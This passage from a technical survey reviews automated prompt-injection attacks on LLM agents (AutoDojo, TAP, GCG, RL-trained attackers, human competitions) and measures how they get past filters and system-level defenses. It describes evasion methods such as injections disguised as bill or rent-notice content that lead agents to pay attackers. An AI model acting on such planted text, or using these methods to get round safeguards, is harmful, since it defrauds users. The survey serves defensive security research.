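| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

The first two defenses are prompt-level. Reminder puts a warning before every tool result, and spotlighting here refers to its weakest version, which uses delimiters. Neither stopped much of the static attack, so searching for a better injection could add little. The next four are filters. PromptGuard and ProtectAI are classifiers like PIGuard. DataFilter is a language model that reads the user's request and the tool result, then returns the result without any injection it finds. The last four are system-level.

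Static testing was most misleading for the filters. PIGuard stopped all 389 static cases, but AutoDojo succeeded in 109. Successes rose from 49 to 130 against DataFilter and from 28 to 60 against ProtectAI. They rose from 10 to 25 against DRIFT, which plans the permitted tool calls but also uses a language model to look for instructions that conflict with the user's task. Ma and colleagues attribute AutoDojo's success against DRIFT to that model, which acts as a filter inside a system-level defense.

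Banking accounts for 81 of the 109 successful attacks against PIGuard, an ASR of 56.3%, compared with 15.2% in Slack and 8.6% in travel. PIGuard did not lower clean utility in banking, so an operator checking ordinary performance there would have found nothing wrong. In travel, where the attack mostly failed, clean utility dropped from 65% to 25% because PIGuard was deleting much of the material the agent needed.

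Defenses differ greatly in how much clean utility they lose to reach a low ASR. CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini but cut clean utility from 66.7% to 26.3%. PIGuard and ProtectAI each reduced it by about 20 points. DataFilter reduced it by less than two points, but AutoDojo succeeded against it more often than against any other defense that had held the static attack below 15%. Progent and ROPE came closest to combining a low ASR with high utility, with single-digit ASRs and utility losses of 3.5 and 7.1 points. ROPE and AutoDojo share developers, which is a reason for caution about ROPE's result, but PIGuard and DRIFT also share developers with AutoDojo and did less well.

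On the AgentDyn suites, again with GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard's ASR rose from 6.6% to 14.8%, ProtectAI's from 8.2% to 19.1%, DataFilter's from 21.4% to 36.6% and DRIFT's from 3.6% to 7.7%. The utility losses were much worse. The agent completed one of the 60 tasks with ProtectAI installed and four with Progent, which had preserved most of the agent's utility on AgentDojo.

AutoDojo sometimes does worse than the static attack, mainly where the defense is weak or absent. The static injection is a blunt command, which works well on a model that obeys it. The search tends to produce subtler text, which passes filters more easily but directs the agent less forcefully. On an undefended agent running Gemini-2.5-Flash, the static attack reached 50.4% and AutoDojo only 34.7%. AutoDojo can fall below the static attack because it is not allowed to return its seeds. Ma and colleagues imposed this ban to measure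 what new wording adds, and they note that a real attacker would use whichever injection worked best. Such an attacker would do at least as well as the better of the two figures in each row of the table.

Only AgentDojo's standard injection is fixed, though Ma and colleagues call the benchmark inherently static. Debenedetti and colleagues presented it as an extensible environment in which others could design adaptive attacks, and AutoDojo is such an extension.

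### How much depends on an old model

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and obeys injected instructions readily. On newer models, the success rates are much lower.

| Target model | Static, no defense | AutoDojo, no defense | AutoDojo, PIGuard | AutoDojo, DataFilter | AutoDojo, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 52.4% | 28.0% | 33.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50.4% | 34.7% | 4.6% | 26.5% | 9.0% |
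| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% | 8.7% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

In a smaller test on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which Ma and colleagues treat as their frontier model, AutoDojo had an attack success rate of 8.2% with PIGuard installed. This was less than a third of the GPT-4o-mini figure, but higher than the static attack's rate on DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defense.

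The 28.0% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what an attacker could achieve against a current model behind PIGuard. A weak model alone doesn't explain it, either. Gemini-2.5-Flash is nearly as vulnerable to the static attack as GPT-4o-mini, yet with PIGuard installed, AutoDojo succeeded against it in only 4.6% of cases. The model has to act on the text that passes the filter, and Gemini-2.5-Flash seems to do so less often.

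The finding that static tests overrate filters is better supported than the headline figure. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, DataFilter cut the static attack's success rate by about 90%, from 22.6% to 2.3%, but cut AutoDojo's only from 16.5% to 14.7%. With PIGuard on the same model, the static attack never succeeded, while AutoDojo still succeeded nearly two thirds as often as it did without the filter. An operator who relied on the static figures would overestimate both filters, even though the model already resists most attacks without them.

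AutoDojo succeeded too rarely on Claude Haiku 4.5 for the defenses to be compared. It succeeded in 7 of 389 cases without a defense and 3 with PIGuard. Against ProtectAI, its success rate was 1.3%, compared with 2.8% for the static attack. Every figure in the study comes from a single run, and Ma and colleagues say they treat only large gaps as findings.

### How precisely the user states the task

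An attack's success also depends on how much the user leaves to the content the agent reads. Ma and colleagues sorted all the user tasks by hand into three grades on this basis.

A fully specified request names the action and all its details, such as changing the user's address to a specific street and city. In a request with open parameters, the user names the action but the agent has to look up some of the details. For example, the user may ask the agent to pay a bill in a certain file, which contains the amount and the payee. An action-open request leaves even the action to outside content, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a given web address.

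The results are again for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo.

| Grade of request | Cases | Static, no defense | AutoDojo, no defense | AutoDojo, PIGuard | AutoDojo, ProtectAI | AutoDojo, DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 127 | 43.3% | 32.3% | 17.3% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Parameters open | 238 | 63.9% | 60.5% | 31.1% | 18.5% | 38.2% |
| Action open | 24 | 87.5% | 79.2% | 54.2% | 45.8% | 54.2% |

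To succeed against a filter that deletes instructions, an injection must not read like one, but it must still cause the agent to act. These requirements conflict when the user has asked only for a change of address. The agent already has everything it needs for that task, so text that merely states facts gives it no reason to send money. An attacker would have to tell the agent to send it, and PIGuard removes that kind of sentence.

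The conflict weakens when the user has asked the agent to pay whatever a bill says. In one run traced by Ma and colleagues, the attacker wanted to redirect a payment to a different account. PIGuard reduced the static injection to a harmless fragment. AutoDojo's version was formatted as part of the bill, and none of its sentences read as an explicit command. PIGuard passed it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled. With a to-do list, the user also delegates the choice of action, so an entry can direct the agent just by being on the list.

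This explains part of the rise from 17.3% to 54.2% with PIGuard installed, but much of the difference exists without any filter. AutoDojo's success rate on an undefended agent rises from 32.3% to 79.2% between the same two grades. PIGuard leaves about 54% of those successes in place for fully specified requests and 68% for action-open ones, so it is only somewhat weaker where the user delegates more. The explanation fits ProtectAI much better, which leaves 12% of the successes for fully specified requests and 58% for action-open ones.

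The 54.2% is also based on only 24 cases, 13 of them successes, from four user tasks. One of the four just asks the agent to read a web page, which another researcher might not call action-open, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their grades are debatable. The first version of the paper reported 64% for action-open tasks behind a filter that had reduced the static attack's success rate to zero. No number of successes out of 24 comes to 64%, so Ma and colleagues probably graded the tasks differently then.

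AutoDojo's 17.3% success rate on fully specified requests behind PIGuard is also low partly because most of those cases are travel tasks. Travel, where attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeed least, supplies 91 of the 127 fully specified cases and none of the action-open ones. AutoDojo succeeded in 22 of the 127 cases but had only 12 successes of any kind in travel. Slack has no fully specified requests, so at least 10 of the 22 successes must have come from banking's 36 cases, a rate of 28% or more.

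AgentDyn provides a larger sample, with 12 action-open tasks and 114 cases. Behind PIGuard, AutoDojo's ASR on GPT-4o-mini was 5.5% for fully specified requests, 15.7% for those with open parameters and 26.3% for action-open ones. The order of the last two is less reliable, because on Gemini-2.5-Flash they were almost equal behind PIGuard (17.4% and 17.5%), and without a defense, requests with open parameters were more vulnerable (65.5% compared with 52.6%). In the daily-errands suite, the grade made little difference, apparently because the agent followed similar steps whatever the user asked. The best-supported conclusion is that fully specified requests are safer than the other two grades.

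System-level defenses mostly removed the pattern. On GPT-4o-mini, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept AutoDojo's ASR to about 10% or less for every grade of AgentDojo task, because they restrict what the agent may do regardless of how the injection is worded. One exception is Progent on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, where AutoDojo succeeded in 5 of the 24 action-open cases (20.8%).

### Comparison with four earlier attacks

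Ma and colleagues also ran four earlier black-box attacks on GPT-4o-mini, allowing each the same number of target runs as AutoDojo uses in six cycles. TopicAttack writes a fictitious conversation that moves gradually from the user's task to the attacker's. It normally uses no feedback, so they also tried it with a feedback loop like AutoDojo's and counted the better of the two versions. RLHammer and PISmith train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and AgentVigil is the tree search from the IterInject comparisons.

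| Defense | Best earlier attack | AutoDojo | Static attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 52.4% | 58.6% |
| PIGuard | 18.1% | 28.0% | 0.0% |
| DataFilter | 5.7% | 33.4% | 12.6% |
| Progent | 5.1% | 7.7% | 8.2% |

AutoDojo beat all four against every defense except DRIFT and ROPE. It tied with PISmith on ROPE. But the static attack also beat all four in three of the four rows above, so they were not running under conditions that suit them. The two trained attackers need far more attempts than this budget provides. PISmith's published schedule pairs 7 injection tasks with 40 user tasks and makes 16 attempts at each pairing in each of ten rounds, for a total of 44,800.

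Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with RLHammer and PISmith trained to their published schedules. Both improved against nearly every defense, PISmith substantially, but AutoDojo remained the strongest attack against eight defenses. This is a fairer test of the methods at full strength, though AutoDojo still had an advantage because it searched directly in the banking, Slack and travel environments, while PISmith trained on AgentDojo's workspace tasks and had to transfer what it learned to the other three. The results support the claim that AutoDojo achieves more with a few thousand runs, but they are weaker evidence about which attack would win with unlimited time.

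### Reused requests and repeated trials

The AutoDojo paper describes no held-out set of user requests, so the reported ASRs appear to come from the same requests that guided the search. This can inflate an ASR even if the search finds no better injection. Suppose six candidates each have a 30% chance of success on each of ten requests. Each will average 3 successes, but the highest score among the six will average close to 5 by chance. Rerunning the top candidate on the same ten requests would remove this inflation, but it would not show whether the wording also works on other requests.

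Selection can't explain the whole rise from 0 to 109 successes against PIGuard, since in each success the agent did what the attacker wanted. It could explain a fair part of a smaller gain, such as the rise from 10 to 25 against DRIFT. A better test would run the search on half of the requests and report the ASR on the other half. The search and the final evaluation did differ in one way for Progent and DRIFT, which both rely on a second language model. The search used a cheaper second model than the final evaluation did, which probably lowered AutoDojo's scores against them.

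The repeated trials are realistic for only some attacks. An attacker who posts a hotel review can edit it every week while many agents read it, but one who emails a false bill to a single company gets few attempts, and each failure gives the company a chance to notice. The attacker also needs a goal with a visible result, such as a payment that arrives.

Comparing injections by their number of successes is harder outside a benchmark. AutoDojo tests every candidate on the same set of requests, so one that succeeds 6 times did better than one that succeeds 4 times. An attacker who receives four payments one week, then changes the wording and receives six the next, doesn't know whether the new wording is better or more agents read the review. With success rates of a few percent, as on the newer models, the attacker would need a great many agents to read each version to tell which works better.

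An attacker could avoid these problems by testing on a copy of the agent that runs a defense whose code is public. The attacker would have to guess which defense the target uses, but could also study the defense itself. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* had coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three defenses, including DRIFT, and use what they found to write natural-language attacks. Attack success rose by up to 50–60%. Information about a defense doesn't always help, since AutoDojo did worse when its optimizer model received PIGuard's scores, but an attacker can learn far more from a defense's code and hidden prompts than from a classifier's scores.

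## Tree search, gradients, reinforcement learning and human attackers

AutoDojo uses a language model to read the scores so far and decide what to try next. Other automated attacks choose the next attempt with a formula, with the target model's gradients, or by training the attacking model. People also attack agents by hand, and they still find injections that automated searches miss.

### Tree search over templates

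*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025), a baseline in tests of both IterInject and AutoDojo, starts from a collection of attack templates with blanks for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal. A small language model changes a template by shortening, expanding or rephrasing it, combining it with another, or writing something in a similar style. Each new version becomes a branch of the one it came from, so the collection grows into a tree.

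The attacker needs to be able to run the agent as an ordinary user would and to see whether each attack worked. A template's score combines its success rate with a bonus for succeeding in cases where earlier templates had failed. To decide which template to change next, AgentVigil uses UCB1, a standard rule for choosing among options of uncertain value:

U(s) = Q(s) + c·√(ln N / n(s))

Q(s) is the score of template s, n(s) is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 0.5 and the search has made 11 visits. A template that scores 0.5 after ten visits gets a U of about 0.74, while one that scores 0.3 after a single visit gets about 1.07. The search therefore works on the second template next, because a score from one visit is a poor estimate of how good the template is.

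AgentDojo's handwritten attacks succeeded 38% of the time against an AgentDojo agent running o3-mini. AgentVigil's starting templates succeeded 63% of the time, and ten rounds of tree search, each adding three new injections, raised this to 71%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better templates rather than the tree search.

The injections transferred unevenly across models and defenses. They were tested on 173 unseen cases, and a case counted as a success if any of the five best injections worked. They succeeded more often than the handwritten attacks on o3-mini (65% against 34%) and GPT-4o-mini (43% against 28%), but less often on GPT-4o (19% against 25%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4% against 8%). The same injections, found without any defense in place, got past the ProtectAI filter more often than the handwritten attacks did (25% against 13%), but less often past a defense that repeats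 the user's request after each tool call (12% against 21%).

IterInject's developers and *VeriGrey* both rebuilt AgentVigil. The *VeriGrey* version changes every template once and leaves out the scoring, so it provides little evidence about the value of the tree search.

### Branching, pruning and gradients

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr) adapts two of other researchers' jailbreaking attacks for use against agents and compares them.

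TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) is a black-box method in which one language model writes injections and another judges them. In each round, the attacking model writes three variants of each injection the search has kept. The agent runs on each variant, and the judge scores the agent's first response from 1 to 10 for how strongly the agent seems to intend to carry out the attacker's goal. The search keeps only the eight highest-scoring variants. With five rounds, it tries at most about a hundred variants. TAP needs more access than AgentVigil because the attacking model sees the agent's full reply and tool calls.

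GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is a white-box method that changes individual tokens. The attacker picks a target output y*, here a sentence in which the agent agrees to carry out the attacker's goal, and tries to reduce

L(x) = −log P(y* | x)

where x is the agent's whole input, including the injection. L falls as the model becomes more likely to produce y*. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of L for the tokens the attacker controls, which gives an estimate of which replacements would reduce L.
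2. Try 256 candidate replacements and compute L for each.
3. Keep the best one and start again.

Hofer and colleagues ran 800 steps per search. They optimized 15 tokens before the attacker's request and 15 after it, and left the request unchanged.

GCG's output contains a request in plain English, surrounded by word fragments and symbols that the search chose only because they made the model more likely to agree. The output often looks encoded, but unlike Base64 text, the fragments cannot be decoded into a sentence. A filter could still flag them as improbable text, and it could read the request without decoding anything.

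### Why black-box search did better

The comparison used 80 task pairs, combining five user tasks with four injection tasks in each of AgentDojo's four environments. Hofer and colleagues ran four separate searches and tested each resulting injection six times. A universal injection is optimized over many task pairs at once, so that it works without knowledge of the user's request.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
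|---|---|---|
| GCG, one task pair | 23.0% | below 1% (transferred) |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | below 1% (transferred) |
| TAP, one task pair | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

GCG could not optimize injections directly on GPT-5, whose weights are private, so its GPT-5 results come from injections optimized on open models. TAP did not run on the study's other open model, Gemma3-4B, for technical reasons. The direct comparison of GCG and TAP therefore depends on one small model.

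Access to the model's weights gave GCG little advantage. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient with random token choices, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time on Slack and workspace tasks, compared with about 25% for the standard version. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, but swapping a token is a large change, so the prediction can easily be wrong. GCG also leaves the request itself unchanged, while TAP can rewrite it and give the agent a reason to act on it.

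The target output is another problem. *Learning to Inject* points out that an attack on an agent succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with the right details, and that a model more likely to agree is not necessarily more likely to make that call. Hofer and colleagues tried using the exact tool call as y* instead, but this worked less well.

A GCG search for one task pair took about 1.5 hours on an Nvidia H200 GPU, and a TAP search took about 0.6 hours. Searches for universal injections took 21.9 hours with GCG and 2.4 hours with TAP. These figures exclude the price of the calls to GPT-5, which wrote TAP's injections. Hofer and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasonable compute budgets, and a much longer GCG search might do better.

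TAP's lead also depended on a strong attacking model. With GPT-5-mini writing the injections, TAP's ASR on single task pairs fell to 36.6%, still well above GCG's. For universal injections it fell to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's 24.1%. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write an injection or wrote one that warned the target agent about the attack. On Qwen3-4B, only 52.3% of the attacks that the judge rated as successful had actually worked.

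### Universal and transferred injections

Universal injections did about as well as tailored ones, although the search optimized them on only 18 task pairs. Hofer and colleagues suggest that optimizing over several tasks keeps the search from producing wording that suits only one. They left the travel environment out of the optimization to test whether the injections would work in a new environment. TAP's universal injections lost little effectiveness there on Qwen3-4B, while GCG's lost more.

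On GPT-5, universal TAP injections worked at least once in 30% of task pairs, compared with about 14% for tailored ones. The two types have similar ASRs in the table because the universal injections worked on more pairs but less reliably on each. The universal injections never worked on GPT-5 in the travel environment.

GCG's injections transferred to related models but to few others. Hofer and colleagues took injections that had succeeded on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven more models, using 20 task pairs. The universal ones had an ASR of 47.5% on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% on Qwen3-32B and 29.6% on Qwen3-235B. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ASR was below 2%, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 7.7%. An attacker therefore can't rely on token sequences optimized on a free model to work against a commercial one. The test did not include TAP's injections, which consist of ordinary sentences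 and may transfer better.

### Training the attacker

RLHammer, PISmith and AutoInject use reinforcement learning to change the weights of the attacking model, so that it becomes more likely to write injections like those that earned a high reward. AutoInject, the method in *Learning to Inject*, samples K injections at a time and gives each an advantage:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward for injection i, and the mean and standard deviation are over the K injections. Training makes injections with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the model learns nothing from a group in which every injection fails, because all the rewards are equal, and most groups are like this when the agent is resistant.

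The three methods deal with this problem differently. According to *Learning to Inject*, RLHammer adds a weaker model to the target environment so that some attempts succeed early on, an arrangement that few real attackers could set up. *PISmith* (2026) keeps the yes-or-no reward but adjusts the training to keep the attacking model's output varied and changes how much weight each attempt carries. AutoInject adds a graded reward by asking a second language model to compare each new injection x with the best one so far, x*:

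R = α·r_sec + β·r_util + γ·r_pref, where r_pref = P(x is better than x*)

Here r_sec records whether the attack succeeded, and r_util records whether the agent also completed the user's task. The weights are α, β and γ. The second model reasons about which injection is more likely to succeed, then answers 1 or 0. AutoInject uses the probability the model assigns to 1 as r_pref.

Suppose four injections all fail and have r_pref values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3. If γ is 1 and the other rewards are zero, their advantages are about −1.1, 0, 1.6 and −0.5. The attacking model learns to write injections more like the third, even though none of them worked. But the r_pref values are only the second model's guesses about the target, and poor guesses would train the attacking model to write the wrong kind of injection.

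On banking tasks with GPT-5-nano, a resistant target, the comparisons raised AutoInject's attack success rate from 25.0% to 36.6% when the attacking model could learn from them, but only from 17.4% to 19.4% when its weights stayed fixed.

AutoInject is a black-box method that uses up to 260 agent runs for each task pair. Its attacking model has only 1.5 billion parameters and writes a suffix to a plain statement of the attacker's goal. On 949 AgentDojo cases, its attack success rate was 58.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best fixed template, and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 1.6% for the best template.

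The comparison with TAP is less clear. *Learning to Inject* reports 42.5% for AutoInject on Qwen3-4B and 36.6% for TAP. The TAP figure matches the run in which GPT-5-mini wrote the injections. TAP reached 44.6% when GPT-5 wrote them.

AutoInject also succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model trained to ignore instructions in data. On a selection of the hardest AgentDojo tasks, AutoInject reached an ASR of 21.9%, while the best of six fixed templates reached 3.1% and the other five never worked. These percentages match 7 and 1 successes in 32 cases, so the estimate is rough. Still, the result shows that a near-zero ASR against templates does not mean the model ignores injected instructions in general.

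To test transfer, *Learning to Inject* trained both AutoInject and RLHammer on GPT-5-nano and tried the results on other models. AutoInject trained each injection with at most 260 runs, and RLHammer trained on 114 banking tasks with 3,900 runs. PISmith's published training schedule is far longer than either. With one fixed attacker goal and 16 banking tasks, AutoInject had an ASR of 45.0% on GPT-4o-mini and RLHammer 22.9%, but neither exceeded 3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a second test, with eight task pairs from all four environments, AutoInject reached 55.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the agent completed the user's task in only 6.7% of runs. Because the results vary this much with the choice of tasks, they are weak evidence about transfer in general.

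Trained attacker models can write ordinary English. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a case in which Llama-3.1-8B at first ignored a request to transfer money. After 20 rounds of training, RLHammer kept the request but added plain sentences claiming that authorization was complete, and Llama complied. A version of Llama with the paper's defensive training still refused. AutoInject sometimes produces suffixes made of unrelated words instead. One recurring pattern of this kind worked in up to 70 task pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Like GCG's fragments, it contains no encoded message.

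### Attacks on twelve published defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of search methods against defenses. Nasr and colleagues describe all such attacks as a loop: propose candidates, score them, select the most promising, and update the method for the next round. GCG follows this loop by replacing tokens, and a person follows it when editing a failed injection. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense isn't robust if any version of the loop defeats it.

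They attacked twelve defenses of four kinds:

- **Prompts:** spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) and RPO.
- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.
- **Filters:** ProtectAI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Secrets:** DataSentinel and MELON, which depend on a prompt that the attacker does not know.

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defenses against jailbreaks, and the tests of StruQ and DataSentinel did not involve agents. Nasr and colleagues tested the other eight defenses on 80 AgentDojo cases from the Slack, travel and workspace environments. They left out CaMeL and similar defenses that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attack would certainly fail in most of the chosen cases. Their conclusion that none of the twelve defenses was robust therefore doesn't extend to those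 designs.

The attack on AgentDojo was an evolutionary search. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated eight new injections at a time, based on earlier attempts, the agent's responses to them, and another model's scores from 1 to 10. The search allowed up to 800 attempts per case.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
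| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini got a perfect score on the static tests with or without a defense, while the search results do show differences. PIGuard was the most effective defense on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the agent's clean utility from 74% to 39%. Against Meta-SecAlign with no other defense, the static attack succeeded 5% of the time and the search 96%. AutoInject succeeded 21.9% of the time against the same model, but it faced harder tasks, used a much smaller attacking model, made fewer attempts and did not see the agent's full output.

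These percentages are the share of cases in which the search found at least one injection that worked. They are not the chance that a given injection will work, which Hofer and colleagues estimated by repeating each test. AutoDojo's 28.0% against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini also comes from a weaker attacker, who sees only successes and has to write one text for many user requests. Nasr and colleagues' attacker could tailor the text to a single case and received PIGuard's scores.

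The search tried Base64 and other encodings, along with foreign languages, poems and false system logs. The paper's printed examples of successful injections against Gemini 2.5 Pro are all in readable English. Many give the agent a plausible reason for the extra action, and Nasr and colleagues note that a filter that flagged such text would also flag many harmless documents.

On the trained defenses, Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when their developers generated new attacks during training. OpenAI has since applied a similar idea to prompt injection. *PISmith* describes OpenAI's GPT-Red as an attacking model that trains alongside a group of defending models, so it has to keep finding new attacks as they improve. OpenAI used it in training GPT-5.6 and reports that the new model had several times fewer failures than the previous one on OpenAI's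 hardest test of direct prompt injection, in which the attack comes through the user's own input.

### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge gave participants one user task and one attacker goal from AgentDojo. They typed an injection into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, without knowing which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. Shorter injections earned more points, which discouraged people from resubmitting the same long text with small changes.

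At least one participant succeeded in every challenge. Both people and the automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. The participants together succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%, but this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Most individual submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON in place, so MELON made the attack much harder but not impossible. Submission rates are a poor overall measure of a defense, because they depend on who took part and how often they tried. For example, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), although the filter is unlikely to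 have helped the attackers.

### How much the attackers knew

Critics could object that these tests give attackers knowledge and resources that few would have in practice. *Learning to Inject* notes that the search by Nasr and colleagues assumes an attacker who can read the agent's full output. An attacker who sends a company a false invoice, for example, can't read that output.

Nasr and colleagues reply that a security test should measure the defense, not the limits of a particular attacker. They follow cryptographers in assuming that the attacker knows how the system works. They accept that a defense may rely on an attack needing too much computation, but only if the amount needed is beyond current technology. In their view, a defense that a GPU cluster can break in a day doesn't meet that standard. They also point out that a test can show only that a serious attempt failed to break a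 defense, not that the defense is robust.

When the search succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success was between 13 and 46 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the defense, and between 38 and 110 on GPT-5 Mini. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the agent, which weakens the budget part of the objection.

Knowledge of the defense helped but was not always necessary. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden request to summarize the tool results, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The search reached an attack success rate of 76% on Llama-3.3-70B without any information about how MELON works. When given the paper and the code, it reached 95% by writing injections that are harmless when the task is to summarize.

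An attacker may not need much expertise to use such information. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants worked from the code of MELON, DataSentinel and DRIFT and uncovered hidden prompts and assumptions. Two of these three defenses depend on keeping a prompt secret. The assistants raised attack success by up to 50–60%, though the typical gain was probably smaller.

Access to the agent's output is the harder condition to meet. An attacker could get it by running a private copy of the agent, and using the same commercial model would avoid having to transfer injections between model families. But the attacker would still have to guess the operator's instructions, the available tools and the user's request. The high success rates are good evidence that these defenses can't guarantee safety, which matters especially where one mistaken payment would be serious. They don't show how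 often attacks will succeed in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a limited protection against unsophisticated attackers.

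## Injections written to read as ordinary content

Many of the successful injections in Nasr and colleagues' tests gave the agent a plausible reason for the extra action. An attacker can write an injection this way from the start, matching the style of the surrounding document and leaving out the commands, urgency and changes of topic common in attacks. The agent still makes the same harmful tool call, but the text no longer resembles the attacks used to train the defense.

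### What defenses learn from their training data

Filters and defended models learn mostly from attacks that tell the model to disregard its instructions, often after the legitimate text. A defense can score well on these attacks by reacting to their wording and position, without checking whether an action serves the user.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe the problem in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. Let z be the label of a training text x (attack or harmless), and let φ(x) be a surface feature, such as whether x contains a certain word. They expect a defense to rely on the feature when

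I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

This can't be literally true if the labels are correct, because the intent then determines the label. But the argument only requires a feature that predicts the label almost as well as the intent does and is easier to learn.

They tested for such shortcuts by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counting how often the model refused each. They compared undefended models with versions trained using SecAlign or StruQ, which teaches a model to follow only instructions in the field reserved for them. These are the results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

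| Model | Defense | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

This is consistent with a flaw in SecAlign's training data, where the injected instruction always came last. Chen and colleagues corrected the flaw in Meta-SecAlign, which the test did not include.

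The evidence on individual words mainly concerns filters. On 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks, the ProtectAI filter flagged 53.9% and the LakeraGuard filter flagged 58.5%. Removing the words lowered these rates to 23.8% and 47.7%, so the words account for more than half of ProtectAI's false alarms but less than a fifth of LakeraGuard's. Li and colleagues report jumps of 40–50 points for trained models as well, but in their results no trained model refused more than 16% of these prompts. They also argue that defenses handle unfamiliar topics badly. Most of the accuracy figures behind that claim match those from the two-question test, so the position of the questions could explain the drop in accuracy.

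All of these errors are refusals of harmless text that has features of an attack. A defense that relies on those features will probably also miss attacks that lack them.

### Rewriting an attack without changing its goal

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks by hand. They kept the attacker's goal, the position of the injection and the tool the agent has to misuse. Each new version made the harmful step part of a plausible workflow, with several reasonable tool calls for the agent to make before it.

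| Defense | ASR, original attacks | ASR, rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| TSGuard | 8.3% | 54.2% |

TSGuard, which checks the agent's proposed tool calls step by step, went from missing 4 attacks to 26, barely better than no defense. A defense that checks more than the planted text can therefore still miss attacks if a model judges each step by how plausible it seems.

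One of their examples starts with a landlord's notice of a rent increase. The planted text corrects a date in the notice, confirms the genuine instruction to raise the monthly payment, and asks for a small one-off transfer to cover the difference. The agent changes the monthly payment first and then pays the attacker, and both steps look like routine banking. Yang and colleagues measure this delay as

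Λ = t_dev − t_inj

where t_inj is the step at which the agent can first read the injection and t_dev is the step at which it first deviates from the user's task. In the rent example, Λ is 2.

The rewriting test is small, and it can't show whether wording or timing matters more because it changes both at once. The new text may be both more persuasive to the agent and harder for the defense to recognize.

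Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, tested one form of delay with 896 matched pairs of injections. Both injections in a pair had the same goal and appeared in the same document, but one demanded the action immediately and the other made it conditional on something the user would say later, such as thanking the agent. Across seven models, agents carried out 2.4% of the immediate demands and 16.5% of the conditional ones. A model trained with SecAlign resisted every immediate demand but carried out 11.8% of the conditional ones.

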